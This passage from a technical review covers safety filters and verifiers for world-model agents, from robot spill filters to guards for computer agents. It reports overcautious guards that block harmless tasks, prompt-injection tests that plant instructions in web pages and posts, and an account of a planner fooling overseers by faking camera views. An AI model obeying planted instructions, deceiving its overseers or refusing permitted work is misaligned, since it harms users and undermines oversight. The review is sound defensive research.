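A separate planner that used the real simulator, and so made no prediction errors, also struggled to stay safe among the moving obstacles. Huang and colleagues attribute this to its short horizon and its lack of a critic for safety costs. They also found that changing the world model's reconstruction training or the size of its latent state had a large effect on safety. The reconstruction result supports the earlier argument for keeping a decoder.

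### Latent safety filters

Some failures become unavoidable before anything has visibly gone wrong. If a robot yanks an open bag of sweets up by its closed end, the sweets may spill even if the robot slows down a moment later. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) built a filter that tries to act before failure becomes unavoidable.

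The filter starts with a failure classifier, $\ell$, which reads a latent state and gives a negative number if the failure has happened and a positive number if it has not. People can label camera images as "spilled" or "not spilled" without writing an equation for how sweets move in a soft bag. A value function then extends this judgement into the future:

$$V(z) = \min\left\{\ell(z),\; \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[V(z')\big]\right\}$$

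Here $z$ is the current latent state and $z'$ is the state that the world model predicts after action $a$. If the model is deterministic, $V$ is the lowest value of $\ell$ that the robot will encounter even if it takes the best possible actions to avoid failure. A negative $V$ means that the robot cannot avoid failure.

Taking the minimum prevents later success from cancelling out a failure. If the classifier's outputs along a path are 0.9, 0.6, −0.2 and 0.8, the minimum is −0.2, which reveals a failure that their sum, 2.1, would hide.

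Nakamura and colleagues trained the value function $V$, and a safe policy for keeping it high, entirely inside the world model. At run time, the filter takes the next action from whatever is controlling the robot and simulates one step. If $V$ for the predicted state is above a threshold, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the safe policy takes over. One step of simulation is enough because $V$ already accounts for later steps. On a real robot, the filter ran 15 times a second. In theory the threshold should be zero, but they used 0.4 in the block-lifting simulation and 0.3 on the real robot to leave room for errors.

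The first test of the filter used a simulated car approaching an obstacle, a problem whose right answers can be calculated exactly. The filter wrongly called 0.3% of states safe and 2.1% unsafe. From 250 starting points where escape was possible, its safe policy avoided the obstacle 240 times. A version that knew the car's true position did so 246 times.

The next test compared the filter with a penalty. A simulated robot had to lift a green block from between two red ones without toppling either. DreamerV3, trained with a penalty for toppling, did this safely in 64% of 50 trials and toppled a red block in the other 36%, although Nakamura and colleagues had tried a range of reward weights. Adding the filter raised the safe success rate to 80%.

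SQRL, an existing method, estimates each action's risk of failure and overrides the action if that risk exceeds a limit. In one experiment with a limit of 0.1, the robot toppled a block in 28% of trials and left the task unfinished in 4%. With a limit of 0.05, it toppled a block in 22% and left the task unfinished in 70%. A stricter veto can therefore remove most of the agent's usefulness while preventing little extra harm.

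In a test on a real robot arm, the task was to lift an open bag of Skittles. Nakamura and colleagues deliberately trained one controller on bad examples, in which people lifted the bag by its closed end while a hidden seal kept the sweets inside. This controller spilled sweets in 11 of 15 trials without the filter and in 4 with it, and 3 of those 4 spills were only one Skittle each. A well-trained controller spilled one Skittle across all its trials, with or without the filter, so the filter did not hinder it. The same filter also slowed or blocked a human operator's risky movements, though it failed on some unfamiliar bags, as a later section describes.

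The filter depends on examples of failure. Of the 1,300 recordings used to train the world model, 150 were demonstrations of people spilling Skittles, and collecting similar examples with acid would be dangerous. Each new safety limit also requires a new value function. The safe policy is based only on safety, so it does not work towards finishing the task while it is in control.

### Guards for agents that use computers

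An agent that operates a computer can also do harm that shows up only later. For example, it may upgrade the system's Python version to get one project running and break other services that rely on the old version. Three guards from 2026 predict the consequences of such an action before it runs. In these systems, the agent proposes one action at a time, so the guards have no set of plans to rank.

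*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model as the world model. The model predicts how the agent's proposed action will change the screen and affect the rest of the task, then checks both predictions against written safety policies. If the resulting risk score exceeds a threshold, SafePred explains the problem and has the agent revise its plan and propose another action, up to a fixed number of attempts. The agent may find a safer route, but each attempt also gives it another chance to propose a harmful action that SafePred misses.

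SafePred was tested on OS-Harm and WASP with an agent based on GPT-4o. OS-Harm covers desktop tasks in which the agent may misbehave or encounter malicious instructions. WASP plants such instructions on web pages. HarmonyGuard, the strongest baseline, also gives the agent feedback but does not predict consequences.

| Guard | OS-Harm: complied with policy | OS-Harm: task succeeded | WASP: complied with policy | WASP: task succeeded |
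|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 22% | 55% | 63% |
| General safety prompt | 95% | 16% | 77% | 55% |
| HarmonyGuard | 93% | 24% | 93% | 76% |
| SafePred | 99% | 35% | 98% | 98% |

SafePred improved both safety and task success, probably because its feedback also steers the agent back to its task. It nearly doubled the number of tokens (the units of text that a language model processes) and roughly tripled the running time. The results provide little evidence about delayed harm, because the unguarded agent already complied in 93% of the 44 OS-Harm tasks that Chen and colleagues classed as long-term risks. A guard could therefore improve on only three. With a general safety prompt, the agent also reached 100% compliance on these tasks, but it completed almost none of them.

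*SeerGuard* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a guard for phone agents, first screens the user's instruction for obvious malice. Before each action, a vision-language model describes the likely next screen and labels the action safe or unsafe. If the label is unsafe, SeerGuard ends the task rather than asking the agent for another attempt.

Yu and colleagues tested it on MobileSafetyBench, which has 150 high-risk and 100 low-risk tasks. They report scores that combine safety and usefulness at several weightings, and these scores imply the following completion rates:

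| Agent | High-risk tasks completed, without → with SeerGuard | Low-risk tasks completed, without → with SeerGuard |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 37% → 13% | 92% → 65% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46% → 16% | 93% → 69% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 43% → 13% | 42% → 34% |

The two stronger agents stopped completing about a quarter of the harmless tasks, a loss of usability that Yu and colleagues describe as minimal. Whether refusing more high-risk tasks is worth this loss depends on the weights, as in the shelf example. One of their scores weights refusing high-risk tasks by $\omega$ and completing low-risk ones by $1-\omega$. GPT-5.1 scores higher with SeerGuard only if $\omega$ is above about 0.57.

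Most of the reduction in risk came from checking each action. With Qwen3-VL, this check alone reduced risk nearly as much as both stages together, while screening instructions alone helped only a little. This makes sense because 136 of the 150 high-risk tasks began with a harmless-looking instruction. In one, the user asks the agent to read a post, and the post contains a command to buy shares. The check still makes many errors. On 204 recorded phone tasks from another test set, half of them unsafe, SeerGuard's model classified 70% correctly.

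*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) replaced the written predictions with a small Dreamer-style world model. A frozen language model turns the instruction, the observation and the proposed action into numbers, and the world model predicts the next latent state. One output estimates whether the action is immediately hazardous, and another detects signs of a hazard up to three steps away, such as an agent moving a confidential file into a folder that it might later share publicly. DreamGuard combines the second estimate over recent steps so that weak warnings can add up.

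A call to DreamGuard takes about 25 milliseconds, compared with 7 to 19 seconds for SafePred in the same tests. On SafetyDrift, the test set whose training portion was used, DreamGuard flagged 96% of unsafe runs and 4% of safe ones. On three other test sets, with the same thresholds, it flagged 74% to 77% of unsafe runs and 10% to 29% of safe ones.

Lin and colleagues also ran the guards live with a GPT-5.1 agent on 48 unsafe and 52 harmless cases. DreamGuard raised the safety rate from 19% to 73%, while success on harmless cases fell from 94% to 90%. The next-best guard, TS-Guard, reached 67%, or three fewer of the unsafe cases, with the same success on harmless cases. SafePred reached 42%, and success on harmless cases fell to 67%. Lin and colleagues were comparing SafePred with their own system, but the contrast with SafePred's original results suggests that such scores depend heavily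 on the tests.

DreamGuard also provides some direct evidence that prediction helps. When Lin and colleagues made it score the current latent state instead of the predicted next one, it raised false alarms on 25% of safe runs in one test set, up from 10%, and caught slightly fewer unsafe runs.

### Leaving the simulation to the agent

A builder could give the agent a world model and let it decide when to look ahead, instead of adding a guard. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (January 2026), Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues tested this with nine vision-language models. The tasks included crossing a frozen lake without falling in, navigating a house, controlling a robot arm and solving Sokoban puzzles. For these tasks, the "world model" was a copy of the real environment, so its predictions were exact.

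Llama 4 Maverick called the tool in over 99% of these tasks, GPT-5 in 21% and the smallest Qwen model in 7%. Average success fell by 4 to 8 percentage points for six of the nine models, stayed the same for one and rose by 1 or 2 points for GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. Some individual tasks were exceptions, such as the frozen lake, where GPT-5 went from 77% to 89%.

Qian and colleagues also tested the models on questions about images, with a video generator as the world model. All but the two Llama models called the generator in fewer than 10% of cases, and GPT-5 never did. Average accuracy hardly changed.

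When agents had to simulate before acting, their average success on the interactive tasks fell further. Agents often repeated the same actions, kept replanning or misread the results. They also tended to simulate only their first guess, although comparing several options might have exposed a mistake. Success was lower when agents called the simulator more often, though this may be partly because they make more calls on harder tasks.

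A better world model would not have fixed these problems on the interactive tasks, because the simulations were already exact. The agents had to interpret the predicted outcomes themselves, whereas a goal verifier is a separate module that does this for them. Qian and colleagues did not test a separate verifier, but their results are a reason not to leave a safety check to the agent's discretion. All nine models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may use simulation better.

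### What a veto needs besides a score

A veto prevents harm only if the agent has something safer to do instead. In Safety-Gymnasium, a robot can avoid all safety costs by staying where it starts. A car on a motorway can't simply stop, so it needs a learned or engineered safe policy like the one in the latent safety filter. Computer agents usually fall back on refusing or stopping, but that can leave a job half done, for example when the agent has deleted a backup and not yet replaced it.

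An attacker may also want the agent to stop. In one of SafePred's tests, text on the screen contained an instruction to abandon the task, and the agent tried to comply. SafePred classified giving up as a policy violation and prompted the agent to continue. But SafePred's published algorithm doesn't specify what the agent should do if it runs out of attempts. DreamGuard doesn't supply a replacement action either, which Lin and colleagues list as a limitation.

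The check also has to finish in time. If a robot arm makes 15 decisions a second, its filter has about 67 milliseconds for each one. SeerGuard needs about 1.7 seconds to check an action, which is acceptable on a phone but far too slow for the robot arm. The system should treat a late verdict as a veto, so the fallback has to be ready before the check begins.

Uncertain cases need a separate rule. DreamGuard blocks an action if the immediate hazard score is high, and puts it on hold if only the combined score is high. A hold could mean asking a person, but in the published procedure it ends the run, as a block does.

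To set the threshold for a hold, Lin and colleagues recorded the highest combined score in each of $n$ safe runs and sorted these scores from low to high. For a tolerated false-alarm rate of $\alpha$, the threshold is the score in position

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

With 99 safe runs and a tolerance of 5%, this is the 95th score. About 5% of new safe runs should then trigger a hold, if they resemble the calibration runs. In the live test, Lin and colleagues set the tolerance at 60%, yet the agent succeeded in 90% of harmless cases, so the setting was a poor guide to false alarms on different tasks. The method also gives no estimate of false accepts, because it uses only safe runs and such an estimate requires examples of harmful plans.

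## Choosing the target and training the verifier

A verifier scores a proxy for the goal, such as resemblance to a photograph, because it can't measure "the cup is safely on the table" directly. Ranking, penalties and vetoes all use this score without checking it, so a poor proxy can lead to bad plans even when the world model's predictions are exact.

### Distance to a goal image

A goal photograph is the easiest target to supply because it requires no labeling. The robot arm's verifier scores plans by their latent distance from the photograph, which works only if states that are close in the latent space are also close in the world.

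Singh (2026) tested that assumption in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* using LeWorldModel, a small world model that encodes each image as a latent state of 192 numbers. In the TwoRoom task, a dot moves around two rooms connected by a doorway. The planner used the cross-entropy method to minimize the squared straight-line distance between the predicted final latent state and the goal's latent state. It reached 94% of goals that were 25 steps away in a recorded trajectory, but only 26% of goals 100 steps away.

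The world model's predictions were not the main problem. Even 75 steps ahead, their error was only 19% of the error from assuming that nothing moves, and the planner never looked more than 25 steps ahead. The cost was a much worse guide, as Singh found by comparing latent distance with true distance for 7,140 pairs of positions:

| True distance (units) | Average latent distance |
|---|---|
| 0–20 | 15.9 |
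| 40–60 | 19.7 |
| 80–100 | 20.6 |
| 100–120 | 20.7 |
| 120–150 | 20.6 |
| 150–300 | 19.9 |

Latent distance hardly changes once the dot is more than about 80 units from the goal, and it falls beyond about 120 units, so a plan can score better by moving the dot away from the goal. In 26 of the 37 failed episodes, the dot ended up farther from the goal than it started. Yet the latent state contained the dot's position, since a linear formula fitted to 350 images recovered it with an average error of 1.7 units.

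Singh also compared four trained versions of the model. The planner reached a larger share of distant goals when a version's latent distance matched true distance more closely, from 14% for the worst match to 80% for the best. Success didn't rise consistently with prediction accuracy. Among the three versions with a reported prediction error, the least accurate reached 80% of distant goals, the middle one 14% and the most accurate 26%. The versions also differed in their training settings, so the comparison doesn't show what made latent distance more useful.

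### Counting steps instead of distance

Singh then kept the same world model and changed only the cost function. One new cost function measured the distance between positions decoded from the latent states. The other used a small network to estimate how many steps apart two images were. The network learned from pairs of frames in the same recording, so it needed no position labels.

| Cost | Correlation with true distance | Extra cost for crossing the wall | Distant goals reached |
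|---|---|---|---|
| Squared latent distance | 0.43 | −4% | 26% |
| Distance between decoded positions | 0.99 | 0% | 88% |
| Estimated number of steps | 0.82 | +24% | 98% |

The step estimate was a poorer measure of straight-line distance than the decoded positions, but it led to better plans. Two points on opposite sides of the wall can be close together and still be many steps apart. For pairs of points the same distance apart, the step estimate was 24% higher when the wall lay between them.

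A learned cost can also fail on imagined states. Singh trained the step estimator on real frames, but the planner used it to compare imagined states with the goal. With Singh's own version of LeWorldModel, the estimator's error was only 3% higher on imagined states than on real ones. With the developers' released version, which predicted less accurately, it was 74% higher. Training the estimator on both kinds of state cut that difference to 11%.

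Even after that correction, the planner reached only 34% of distant goals with the developers' version, compared with 70% with decoded positions and 14% with latent distance. Singh's explanation is that the linear formula works better than the network when imagined states drift away from real ones. A builder should therefore train a verifier on the imagined states it will score, and compare it with a simpler alternative. All of these results come from one very simple environment.

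### Exact predictions and worse plans

Two months later, You, Tao and colleagues removed prediction error by running every candidate plan in a copy of the simulator and encoding the final image (*Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold*, 2026). The table shows the percentage of TwoRoom goals they reached by scoring plans with latent distance and with a graph-based alternative.

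| Steps to goal | Latent distance, learned predictions | Latent distance, exact predictions | Graph distance, learned predictions | Graph distance, exact predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 92% | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| 50 | 65% | 58% | 100% | 100% |
| 75 | 24% | 19% | 94% | 100% |

When the planner scored outcomes by latent distance, exact predictions lowered its success by 5 to 8 points compared with learned ones. You and colleagues examined the 16 goals that the planner missed at 25 steps. If the dot had moved straight towards the goal from where it stopped, the latent distance would have risen at first and fallen below its starting value only close to the goal. With exact predictions, staying put therefore scored better than advancing. The researchers suggest that errors in the learned predictions sometimes made advancing score better, which happened to be the right choice.

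The drop is weak evidence because it comes from a single run with 100 goals at each distance. At 25 steps, the planner with exact predictions missed 11 goals it had reached with learned predictions and reached 3 it had missed. There is stronger evidence that removing every prediction error did not fix the planner. Searching four times as many candidates didn't fix it either, raising success by at most 3.2 points on any of the four tasks tested. On two other tasks, moving a cube and pushing a block, exact predictions usually helped when the planner used latent distance, raising success by up to 15 points.

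The graph-based cost uses latent distance only over short ranges, where it is reliable. You et al. encoded 5,000 training images and linked two images if each was among the other's 15 nearest neighbours. A plan's cost is the length of the shortest path along these links from its predicted final state to the goal.

A few bad links can make this measure unreliable. In one graph, two links went through the wall, and the planner reached only 16% of the goals whose routes used them, compared with 96% of the others. On the longest tasks, the planner succeeded only 74% of the time with the cube and 36% with the block, even when it had both exact predictions and the graph. You et al. suggest that the encoder may produce nearly the same latent state whether the gripper is holding a cube or is a few millimetres away from it.

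Singh's step estimate and the graph also give the same distance in both directions. This is fine for a dot in a room, but not for a glass that falls off a shelf and breaks, because the fall can't be undone. A verifier for irreversible harm needs a distance measure that depends on direction.

### Classifiers trained on labelled outcomes

When one picture can't capture the goal, a builder can train a classifier on labelled examples of success or failure, as Nakamura and colleagues did with spilled sweets. The classifier can then learn to ignore differences that don't matter, such as the position of a shadow. But what it learns depends on what the labels cover. The failure labels in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) mark visible hazards, so a classifier trained on them would not learn to recognise a hazard the camera can't show.

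A classifier trained on one kind of failure also can't adopt a new limit without more training. *AnySafe* (2025) describes a more flexible filter, which counts a state as a failure if its latent similarity to a specified state exceeds a calibrated threshold. People can change the specified state while the robot is running. Latent similarity should suit this job better than finding a distant goal, because the filter only has to recognise states close to the forbidden one. It could still miss a small but important difference, such as a crack in a glass.

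### Asking a vision-language model

A vision-language model, which takes both images and text, can judge many tasks without a new classifier for each, because the builder only has to write the instruction. *DreamSteer*, by Cui, Arnaud and colleagues, used one to help choose a robot arm's movements. The arm's control model proposed five short movements, and the system added a few simple ones, such as moving up or opening the gripper. A world model simulated ten steps of each, and the vision-language model estimated the progress from each simulated frame to the next. The arm then carried out the movement with the highest total estimated progress.

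The arm picked up and placed four objects that the control model handled poorly in 66% of 80 trials, up from 24%. It failed every time when it chose at random from the same movements, so the scores clearly helped. They helped less when the arm had to choose the named object among similar ones, which it touched or tried to grasp in 56% of trials, up from 39%.

Some failures came from what Cui and colleagues call a "magic grasp", in which the world model simulated the arm picking up an object it couldn't hold. The vision-language model did not always reject these simulated outcomes. It also misjudged some movements because it had only one camera view.

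A verifier can have good overall accuracy and still confuse which object the instruction means. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu et al., 2026) studied Robometer, a model that scores videos of robots, using a simulated robot that tried to open the middle of several drawers. Robometer scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. When the failure was opening the wrong drawer, it did so only 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

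Only about 17% of the failures were of this kind. In most of the others the robot made little progress, and Robometer ranked successes above those about 91% of the time. The overall figure is the weighted average:

$$0.17 \times 0.54 + 0.83 \times 0.91 \approx 0.85$$

In another set of attempts, Robometer's test for success accepted 89% of failures where the robot opened the wrong drawer, but only 73% of real successes. When Luo and colleagues trained the robot to raise Robometer's score, it opened the right drawer more often, but also the wrong one.

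Judging unfamiliar robots is also difficult. In *RoboJev*, Chen (2026) trained a vision-language model on about 52,600 records of robot attempts. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures, was 95% on new recordings of a robot from its training data. It was 78% on recordings from unfamiliar laboratories and robots, about the same as before this training. The model's probabilities also became less reliable on these unfamiliar recordings, so a threshold that works in one laboratory may not work in another. The model did worse on them when given only the final frame, which is a reason to give a verifier the whole imagined trajectory.

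Some videos don't show enough for anyone to judge the outcome. The person labelling 200 publicly shared clips found 65 too ambiguous to call a success or a failure. A verifier should therefore be able to return "can't tell", which the system can treat as a hold.

When asked for a yes or no, the vision-language model in *VLAW* (2026) accepted too many failed attempts. *VLAW* therefore counted an attempt as a success only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8, which substantially reduced false accepts. But the model had already missed 7 of 22 real successes with the original yes-or-no question, and a stricter threshold can't recover them.

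### Conditions written as logic

Instead of training a judge, a builder can write the target as a formula. Signal temporal logic, which *Zero-Shot Signal Temporal Logic Planning with Disjunctive Branch Selection* (2026) uses for planning, combines numerical conditions with operators such as "always" and "eventually". A rule for the cup might be

$$\mathbf{G}_{[0,T]}\,(d_{\text{glass}} \ge 5)\;\wedge\;\mathbf{F}_{[0,T]}\,(d_{\text{table}} \le 2)$$

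Here $\mathbf{G}$ means "always" and $\mathbf{F}$ means "eventually", from the start of the plan to time $T$. The robot must stay at least 5 centimetres from the glasses throughout, and at some point the cup must be within 2 centimetres of its place on the table. The rule covers every step of the plan, and people can read and change it.

It also contains a mistake. "Eventually" requires the cup to reach its place only once, so even a perfect checker would pass a plan in which the robot puts the cup down and immediately takes it away again. Requiring the cup to reach its place and stay there, written $\mathbf{F}\mathbf{G}$, fixes this.

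The formula also needs values for the two distances. *Bridging Perception and Planning* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) says that existing methods get such information from maps prepared in advance, which work poorly in unstructured real settings. A learned detector could estimate the values from the latent state, but its errors would carry over into the verdict. The related logic in *Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models* (2026) needs every concept to be either true or false at every step. Something has to judge whether a concept such as "the glass is cracked" is true, and the precise formula may hide how unreliable that judgement is.

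### Goals that cannot be reached

A target can also be impossible. If someone has removed the table shown in the goal photograph, a distance score still ranks the candidate plans, and the robot carries out the one that looks closest because no value of the score means that the goal can't be reached.

The same problem arises when an agent invents its own intermediate goals. *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* (Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues, 2024) studies it in a grid game where the player must collect a sword and a shield, avoid lava and then defeat a monster. A learned generator proposes states for the agent to aim for. Some can never occur, such as a picture of the game with no player in it. Others are possible in the game but not from the current position. For example, a player who has picked up the sword can't drop it, so every state in which the player doesn't have it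 is out of reach.

About 3% of the generated targets could never occur, and about 5% were unreachable from where the player was. These rates matter more when a plan depends on several targets. If each target has an independent 8% chance of being impossible, a chain of five has a 34% chance of containing at least one impossible target. The planner may also favour such chains, since an impossible step can make a plan appear shorter.

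Zhao and colleagues added an evaluator that estimates how many steps the agent would need to reach a target. After each recorded move from state $s$ to state $s'$, it updates its estimate for a target $g$:

$$D(s,g) \leftarrow 1 + D(s',g)$$

The estimate for $s'$ is 0 if the move reached the target, and infinity if the episode ended without reaching it. For impossible targets, repeated updates push the estimate upwards. The evaluator learns a probability for each number of steps, so the agent can reject a target it is unlikely to reach within the time allowed.

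A common method trains the evaluator only on targets from the same episode. The agent could reach most of these, so the evaluator learns little about impossible targets. Zhao and colleagues drew half of their examples from the same episode, a quarter from other episodes and a quarter from the generator. The generator's proposals expose the evaluator to the mistakes it will have to catch.

Zhao and colleagues tested the evaluator with three kinds of planning agent. Skipper and LEAP, which plan through intermediate goals, pursued fewer impossible targets and did better on unfamiliar versions of the games. Dyna, which learns from imagined moves, improved when it ignored the ones the evaluator rejected. They also wrote a version for Dreamer but lacked the computing power to produce results, so the evidence comes only from small grid games. The evaluator can also wrongly reject a safe target that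 the agent could reach, and the agent may then turn to a riskier one.

### Side effects and delayed harm

A target that describes only success leaves out side effects. In their drawer experiments, Luo and colleagues measured one side effect by counting every attempt in which the robot opened the wrong drawer, even if it also opened the right one. After training against Robometer, the success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, and by their figures, attempts that opened both drawers account for about 4.8 of those points. When the robot trained on the simulator's own record of success instead of a learned judge's scores, such attempts account for about 3.4 points of a 13.9-point rise. The margins of error are wide, but even a perfectly accurate success label would not include this side effect.

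Forbidding all other changes doesn't work well either. Luo and colleagues tried giving no reward when any other object moved, but the robot often nudged the other drawers slightly even in successful attempts, so those attempts lost their reward. It worked better to return the other objects to their original positions in the simulator and then score the new images. The robot then got no credit for opening the wrong drawer, but it wasn't penalised either. A builder who cares about such changes has to decide which ones matter and how much movement to allow.

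Some harm appears only after the imagined trajectory ends. The value function in a latent safety filter can predict later failures, but only those its classifier recognises. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) gives a simulated example in which a vehicle overheats as it drives through a hot region. The ordinary camera doesn't show the damage until the vehicle leaves the region, but an infrared camera shows the heat directly.

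If people label failures from the ordinary images, the vehicle appears safe while it stays in the heat and appears to fail only when it drives out. A filter trained on those labels could treat leaving as the dangerous action and keep the vehicle inside. The simulation tests whether a filter avoids overheating or only avoids visible signs of it.

### The diamond in the vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) present an extreme version of this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report published by the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research organisation. In their thought experiment, an AI system controls a vault full of machinery and must protect a diamond from thieves. A world model predicts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. People judge some of these predicted videos, and a verifier learns to predict their approval. The planner then searches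 for actions that lead to a video people would approve of.

Many of the plans are too complicated for people to follow, so they can judge only the video. One plan keeps the thief out, while another lets the thief take the diamond and makes the camera show a picture of the diamond. If both plans lead to the same predicted video, the verifier must give them the same score. If the real defence occasionally fails and the fake picture never does, the plan that allows the theft gets the higher score. In both cases, the world model has made no mistake and the verifier has correctly predicted human approval.

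More cameras would make this harder, but a capable enough planner might find a way to fool all of them. Christiano and colleagues agree that independent sensors are a sensible precaution, but they consider it dangerous to depend on adding sensors faster than the planner can find ways around them.

They propose scoring the world model's internal information about the vault rather than its prediction of what the camera will show. To predict the fake picture correctly, the model must somehow represent the fact that the camera would stop showing the real room. They would therefore train an extra output, called a reporter, that uses the model's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The verifier would reject any plan for which the answer was no.

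The argument works better for a tampered camera than for a perfect fake diamond. If the real diamond and the fake would always look the same, a model trained only to predict images doesn't need to distinguish them. It may leave out the difference, as MuZero's hidden state could leave out the open gate, and the reporter can't recover information that the model didn't keep.

Even when the model has the information, training the reporter to give it is difficult. People can supply correct answers only for situations they understand, and two very different reporters would fit those answers equally well. A "direct translator" turns the model's internal information into a truthful answer, while a "human simulator" predicts what a person would say after watching the video. They disagree only when the video would fool a person, and the training data contains no reliable answers for those cases. If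 the training data includes people's mistakes, the human simulator fits it better.

Christiano and colleagues consider several ways to get better data. A person could operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then record what really happened. This would catch a reporter that imitates an ordinary observer, but not one that imitates an observer who checks for every trick a person could think of. Such a reporter would still miss a trick that relies on physics people don't understand. AI assistants could help people learn more, but teaching people everything the world model has learned might take far more computing power than training the model did.

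The model might also represent the world in terms that don't match human concepts. If it records what is at every point in space, finding the diamond is fairly simple. But the most accurate model might contain nothing that corresponds neatly to "diamond" or "thief", and it would then be unclear how to translate its calculations into an answer.

Another option is to change how the reporter learns. The human simulator gives the same answer whenever the video looks the same, so one proposal is to reward reporters whose answers vary more. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample. A reporter could use the model's internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the answers a person would find plausible, which would make its answers more varied but no more truthful.

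Christiano and colleagues still find it plausible that ordinary training would produce the direct translator, since the model already represents the situation internally. But they reject a method if they can describe any coherent case in which it fails, however unlikely, because they want one that still works when the AI system is far more capable than the people checking it.

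## Errors in the imagined future

A verifier with the right target can still pass a plan that ends badly, because it scores a predicted outcome. If the world model wrongly predicts that a tower of blocks will stay standing, even a perfect detector of fallen towers will accept the plan. Prediction errors can make a plan look better or worse, but learned world models often drift towards familiar, uneventful outcomes, which makes the verifier more likely to accept bad plans.

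### How small errors grow

Because each prediction becomes the input to the next, an error in the first step shifts the starting point of the second, which adds an error of its own. Suppose that each step adds an error of at most $\epsilon$ and multiplies any existing error by at most $L$. After $H$ steps, the total error is at most

$$\epsilon\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{H-1})$$

If the error is 1 millimetre per step over 15 steps, this limit is 15 millimetres when $L$ is 1, about 72 millimetres when $L$ is 1.2, and less than 5 millimetres when $L$ is 0.8. $L$ is above 1 where small differences have large effects, such as when a glass is near the edge of a shelf. A model that predicts single steps well can therefore still be badly wrong by the end of a plan.

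Errors can also enter before the first predicted step. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained a world model based on Dreamer 4 using 200 simulated tasks and traced some of its prediction errors to the encoder. Given an unfamiliar maze, the model could reconstruct the agent and the goal in the right places but with the walls of a maze from its training data. It then predicted every later step in the wrong maze.

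At other times the dynamics model largely ignored the action. This is especially bad for a verifier, because all candidate plans then lead to much the same predicted future and get similar scores. Over several steps, the model also predicted impossible events, such as the ball in the video game Pong jumping back into play when a player had scored.

Hansen and Wang found that these errors were concentrated in situations with little training data. On ten tasks left out of training, the model's predictions were less accurate than repeating the last camera image. Retraining only the dynamics model on 50 recordings of random actions per task barely helped, since more data about how things move is of little use if the encoder still misrepresents the scene. Retraining the encoder and decoder as well made the predictions more accurate than the repeated image.

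They also developed warning signals that need no labels. One decodes a predicted latent state into an image, encodes that image again, and measures how far the result is from the original prediction. On new recordings of the training tasks, this signal had a correlation of about 0.8 with the prediction error. A single score for the whole scene may still hide a dangerous error in one part of it. According to *MEND* (2026), which scores separate patches of the predicted scene, errors become more concentrated in one area as they grow.

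### Why wrong predictions often look safe

Dreamer 4's developers trained its world model on an even sample of recordings so that it wouldn't predict too many successes. A similar bias can arise in unfamiliar situations, where a model may predict familiar outcomes, which are mostly safe if its training recordings contain few accidents.

Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, studied this tendency in the type of world model that Dreamer uses. They predicted 50 steps ahead in four simulated tasks, such as making a two-legged robot run, and then carried out the same actions in the simulator. For comparison, they examined a model that works directly with joint positions and speeds, whose predictions became unstable when it started from an unfamiliar state. The Dreamer-style model's predictions moved back towards familiar states instead, while the predicted body positions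 grew less accurate.

The Dreamer-style model also predicted higher rewards than the actions earned, probably because its familiar states were mostly ones where the agent was doing well. A verifier might detect an error if the prediction were unstable, but a smooth prediction of a normal run gives it no sign of one. Berger and colleagues call their evidence for the drift qualitative because it comes from plots of the predicted paths, but they measured the errors in position and reward directly.

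Prediction errors can reduce safety. In a heating experiment described below, a model that used only an ordinary camera wrongly predicted that wax would overheat when a robot lifted it off a hotplate.

### A car that jumps out of danger

A latent safety filter learns its value function inside the world model, so the value function becomes too optimistic if the simulation wrongly shows the agent escaping a failure. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy give the example of a simulated car that must stay out of two areas. The world model's training data contain no examples of the car entering one of them. When the model simulates a path into that area, the car jumps to a safe position outside it, so the filter has no failure to detect.

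Their remedy is an ensemble of small networks, ten for the car and five for the robot tasks. Each network predicts the next latent state from the current state and the action. The networks learn from the same data but start with different random settings. Their predictions tend to agree in situations the data cover well and disagree elsewhere.

Each network $k$ predicts a bell curve $p_k$ of possible next states, and the disagreement is

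$$u = H\!\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k\right) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(p_k)$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of how spread out a prediction is, and $K$ is the number of networks. If an outcome is truly random and every network predicts the same wide curve, the two terms cancel and $u$ is zero. If the networks predict narrow curves in different places, $u$ is large. The measure thus separates missing knowledge from ordinary chance.

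Seo and colleagues then changed the filter's definition of failure:

$$\tilde{\ell} = \min\{\ell(z),\; \kappa(\epsilon - u)\}$$

Here $\ell$ is the failure classifier's output, $\kappa$ is a positive constant and $\epsilon$ is now the limit on disagreement. The result is negative if the classifier detects a failure or if $u$ exceeds the limit. They set the limit from held-out recordings, with a sorting method like the one DreamGuard uses for its holds. Because the value function accounts for future states, the safe policy steers the robot away before it reaches a state where the predictions become unreliable.

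The ensemble has to evaluate the whole step, including the action, because the jump ends in a familiar position. The car's filter classified states as safe or unsafe with 94% balanced accuracy when it used the ensemble, compared with 78% when it used a detector that examined only the predicted state.

The main simulated test was to pull out the middle of three stacked blocks and leave the top one resting on the bottom one. A harder version varied the blocks' size, weight and friction.

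| Filter | Failed | Unfinished | Failed, harder version | Unfinished, harder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 1% | 52% | 0% |
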